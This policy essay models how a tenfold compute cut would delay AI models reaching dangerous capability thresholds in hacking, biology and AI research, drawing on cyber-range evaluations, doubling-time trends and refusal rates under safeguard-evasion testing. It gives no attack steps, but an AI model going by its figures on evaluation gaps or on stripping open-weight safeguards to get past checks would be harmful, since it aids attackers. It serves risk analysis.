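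A model also adds little danger until it can do something an attacker could not already do. Suppose a novice has a hacking skill of 20, a criminal group 50 and a state agency 80. A model at 45 greatly expands what the novice can do but mostly saves the other two time. At 55, it starts to expand what the criminals can do too. As models steadily improve, they cross a different threshold for each kind of attacker, starting with novices. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that models have already crossed that first threshold.

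Harm can also grow without any new capability. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks their AI tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

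### Before and after the threshold

Suppose a capability index rises by one point a month, a tenfold compute cut lowers it by nine points, and models become dangerous at 170. Suppose also that the world cuts its compute tenfold for one year from 1 January 2027, while research continues at its usual pace.

| Best model when the cut begins | Danger arrives without the cut | Danger arrives with the cut | Time gained |
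|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | December 2026 | December 2026 | None |
| 169 | February 2027 | November 2027 | 9 months |
| 166 | May 2027 | January 2028 | 8 months |
| 160 | November 2027 | January 2028 | 2 months |
| 155 | April 2028 | April 2028 | None |

The cut costs nine index points in every row, but it gains anywhere from nine months to nothing. (The table leaves out the time developers need to finish a full-sized training run once the chips return.)

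The 169 row assumes that developers are not close to finishing the dangerous model when the cut comes. If its training run has a week left, a tenth of the chips can finish it in ten weeks, or sooner if the developer takes chips from other work.

The last row would improve if the cut also slowed research, which it probably would. Developers who were left permanently eight months behind would cross the threshold about eight months late, even if the cut had ended long before then.

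### The UK's hardest hacking test

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges.

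In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

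OpenAI's models improved a lot in one generation on a test with many separate problems, though the improvement looks smaller than on Zero Energy alone, where they seemed to go from useless to fully capable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), compared with 34 (15 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still left most of them unsolved.

AISI made both kinds of measurement for a single model, Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones. An early version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average but finished the whole attack in only three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten.

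The conditions of the Zero Energy test make it harder to say what the models could do to a real company. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, all of which probably made the attack easier. But Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' original security research led it to suspect they had further abilities. These conditions affect where the threshold for real attacks lies, but not how many months a compute cut would delay models from reaching it.

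### Smoother measures of hacking ability

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon's doubling time at 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months.

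Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals to apply METR's method to hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Nobody has measured how hacking ability responds to compute. If it responds as software tasks do, a tenfold cut costs about 1.5 doublings.

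| Trend | Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 15 months |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 12 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 9 months |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 7 months |

AISI's trend held well until spring 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded it. The institute could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The tasks could therefore measure little further progress by the time the Astra models arrived, so they can't show whether those models were also ahead of the trend.

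Even after a model solves a task every time, later models can improve by solving it faster and for less money. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, according to Constantin. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

### The threshold depends on the budget

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the time horizon. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On The Last Ones it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects more tokens would improve performance further.

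McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The two hacking benchmarks were The Last Ones and a set of 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. Larger inference budgets raised hacking scores substantially, and newer models usually did better at large budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore understate how far models have advanced.

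The same model might be harmless with 2.5 million tokens and dangerous with 100 million. A state agency that can pay for long runs would then be able to do dangerous things with it before a petty criminal could. A compute cut that made tokens scarce could take that ability away from some poorer attackers, without any change to the model.

### What a late cut can still do

Once a model has passed the threshold, a compute cut limits the number of attacks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost, a million dollars pays for about 6,000 break-ins like the one in the test. If scarcity made each one ten times as expensive, the same money would pay for about 600.

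That would help against the threat that worries Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he attributes the risk to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale. It would help much less against threats where a single success could cause a catastrophe.

Defenders would lose chips too. Horne credits AI with helping companies find and fix weaknesses faster than ever, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. A cut at that point might have slowed repairs more than attacks.

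A late cut can also delay the spread of a dangerous capability. OpenAI can monitor who uses its models and refuse some requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. People who download an open-weight model can remove such safeguards. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to six months in early 2026, so a cut two months after a frontier model crossed the threshold would still come before open-weight models crossed it. Their developers would need training compute to catch up, though distilling the frontier model would reduce the amount.

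The cut would do little about models that attackers already have. The NCSC says that recent attackers relied partly on cheap open models. Smaller open models can run on consumer hardware, which Buterin's proposal would exempt.

### Biology

Biological capabilities have also improved quickly, but that improvement is harder to convert into a delay. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid gains in every field it tested, including biology, chemistry and hacking, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. Models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and later completed 50 percent. Biology tests more often compare a model's answers with experts' answers, which gives a score but no doubling time.

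OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent in April 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. From these results, one might have expected AI to make novices much more capable in the laboratory.

The models of mid-2025 answered questions at above expert level, but there was no visible jump in what novices could do in the laboratory. Active Site, a research organization, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI and 7 percent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

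Today's models are much stronger, so the same trial might now find a large effect. But novices may fail mainly because they lack manual skill, which advice may not fix. In that case, a compute cut would delay better advice by the usual number of months but prevent little harm.

### AI research

It is not clear whether the automation of AI research has a threshold. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic came while people still directed the work. One possible threshold is the point at which each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large.

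Suppose better models speed up research by 10 percent, and the resulting models add another 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains add up to 20 percent. If each gain is instead 90 percent as large as the one before, they add up to 100 percent. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total keeps growing unless something else stops it. When each gain is about as large as the one before, a small change in how much AI contributes to research makes a very large difference to the total.

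### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Developers have tried to avoid crossing a threshold unnoticed by testing models at fixed intervals of effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and also every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests after every doubling.

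At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute quadruples in six months and doubles in three. At nine index points per factor of ten, those increases add about 5.4 and 2.7 points. A model could cross a threshold at any point between tests, so each test needs to give warning at least as far ahead as the next test.

A large gain can also come with little extra training compute. The step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 raised the index by more than a fourfold increase in compute normally would, yet a company that counted only its FLOP would have had no reason to test R1. Similarly, the later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, another of AISI's ranges. A developer could instead measure effective compute with benchmarks, but it would then have to run tests on a model before it could decide whether the model needed testing.

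OpenAI dropped the twofold rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. Anthropic kept the fourfold rule in October 2024 but added a second trigger, six months of improvements from later stages of training. Its 2026 version relies mainly on risk reports every three to six months, a schedule that largely replaces the effective compute trigger.

During a compute cut, testing for dangerous capabilities at fixed time intervals is probably better than testing after each fourfold increase in effective compute. A developer with a tenth of its former compute would need about 16 months to train a model with four times the effective compute of its best earlier one. The fourfold rule would require no tests in that time, even if people found more dangerous ways to use the existing models.

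### When will the danger arrive?

Suppose the index still rises one point a month and the best model is at 160, but nobody knows the threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 155 and 185. A lasting tenfold cut, after which growth continues, delays progress by exactly nine months.

| Time from now | Chance that models are dangerous without a cut | With a lasting tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
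| Today | 17% | 17% |
| One year | 57% | 27% |
| Two years | 97% | 67% |

If models are not dangerous yet, they become dangerous within 25 months without the cut. With the cut, they become dangerous nine months later, between nine and 34 months from now. Knowing the delay exactly does not narrow that 25-month range. If the delay could instead be anything from seven to 12 months, the standard deviation of the arrival date, a measure of its typical error, would rise only from 7.2 months to 7.4.

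The uncertainty matters even more for a temporary cut. Under the same assumptions, with research unaffected, a one-year cut has a 17 percent chance of coming too late and a 43 percent chance of ending before it makes any difference. It gains a little over two months on average, and has only a 10 percent chance of gaining the full nine. If the cut left research permanently eight months behind, it would gain about eight months even if it came too early, so timing would matter less.

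The range in this example is invented, but real thresholds are also hard to locate. AISI says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. For example, the Zero Energy test took five months to build. The UK's AI minister said officials had not expected a model to solve it until 2027, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.
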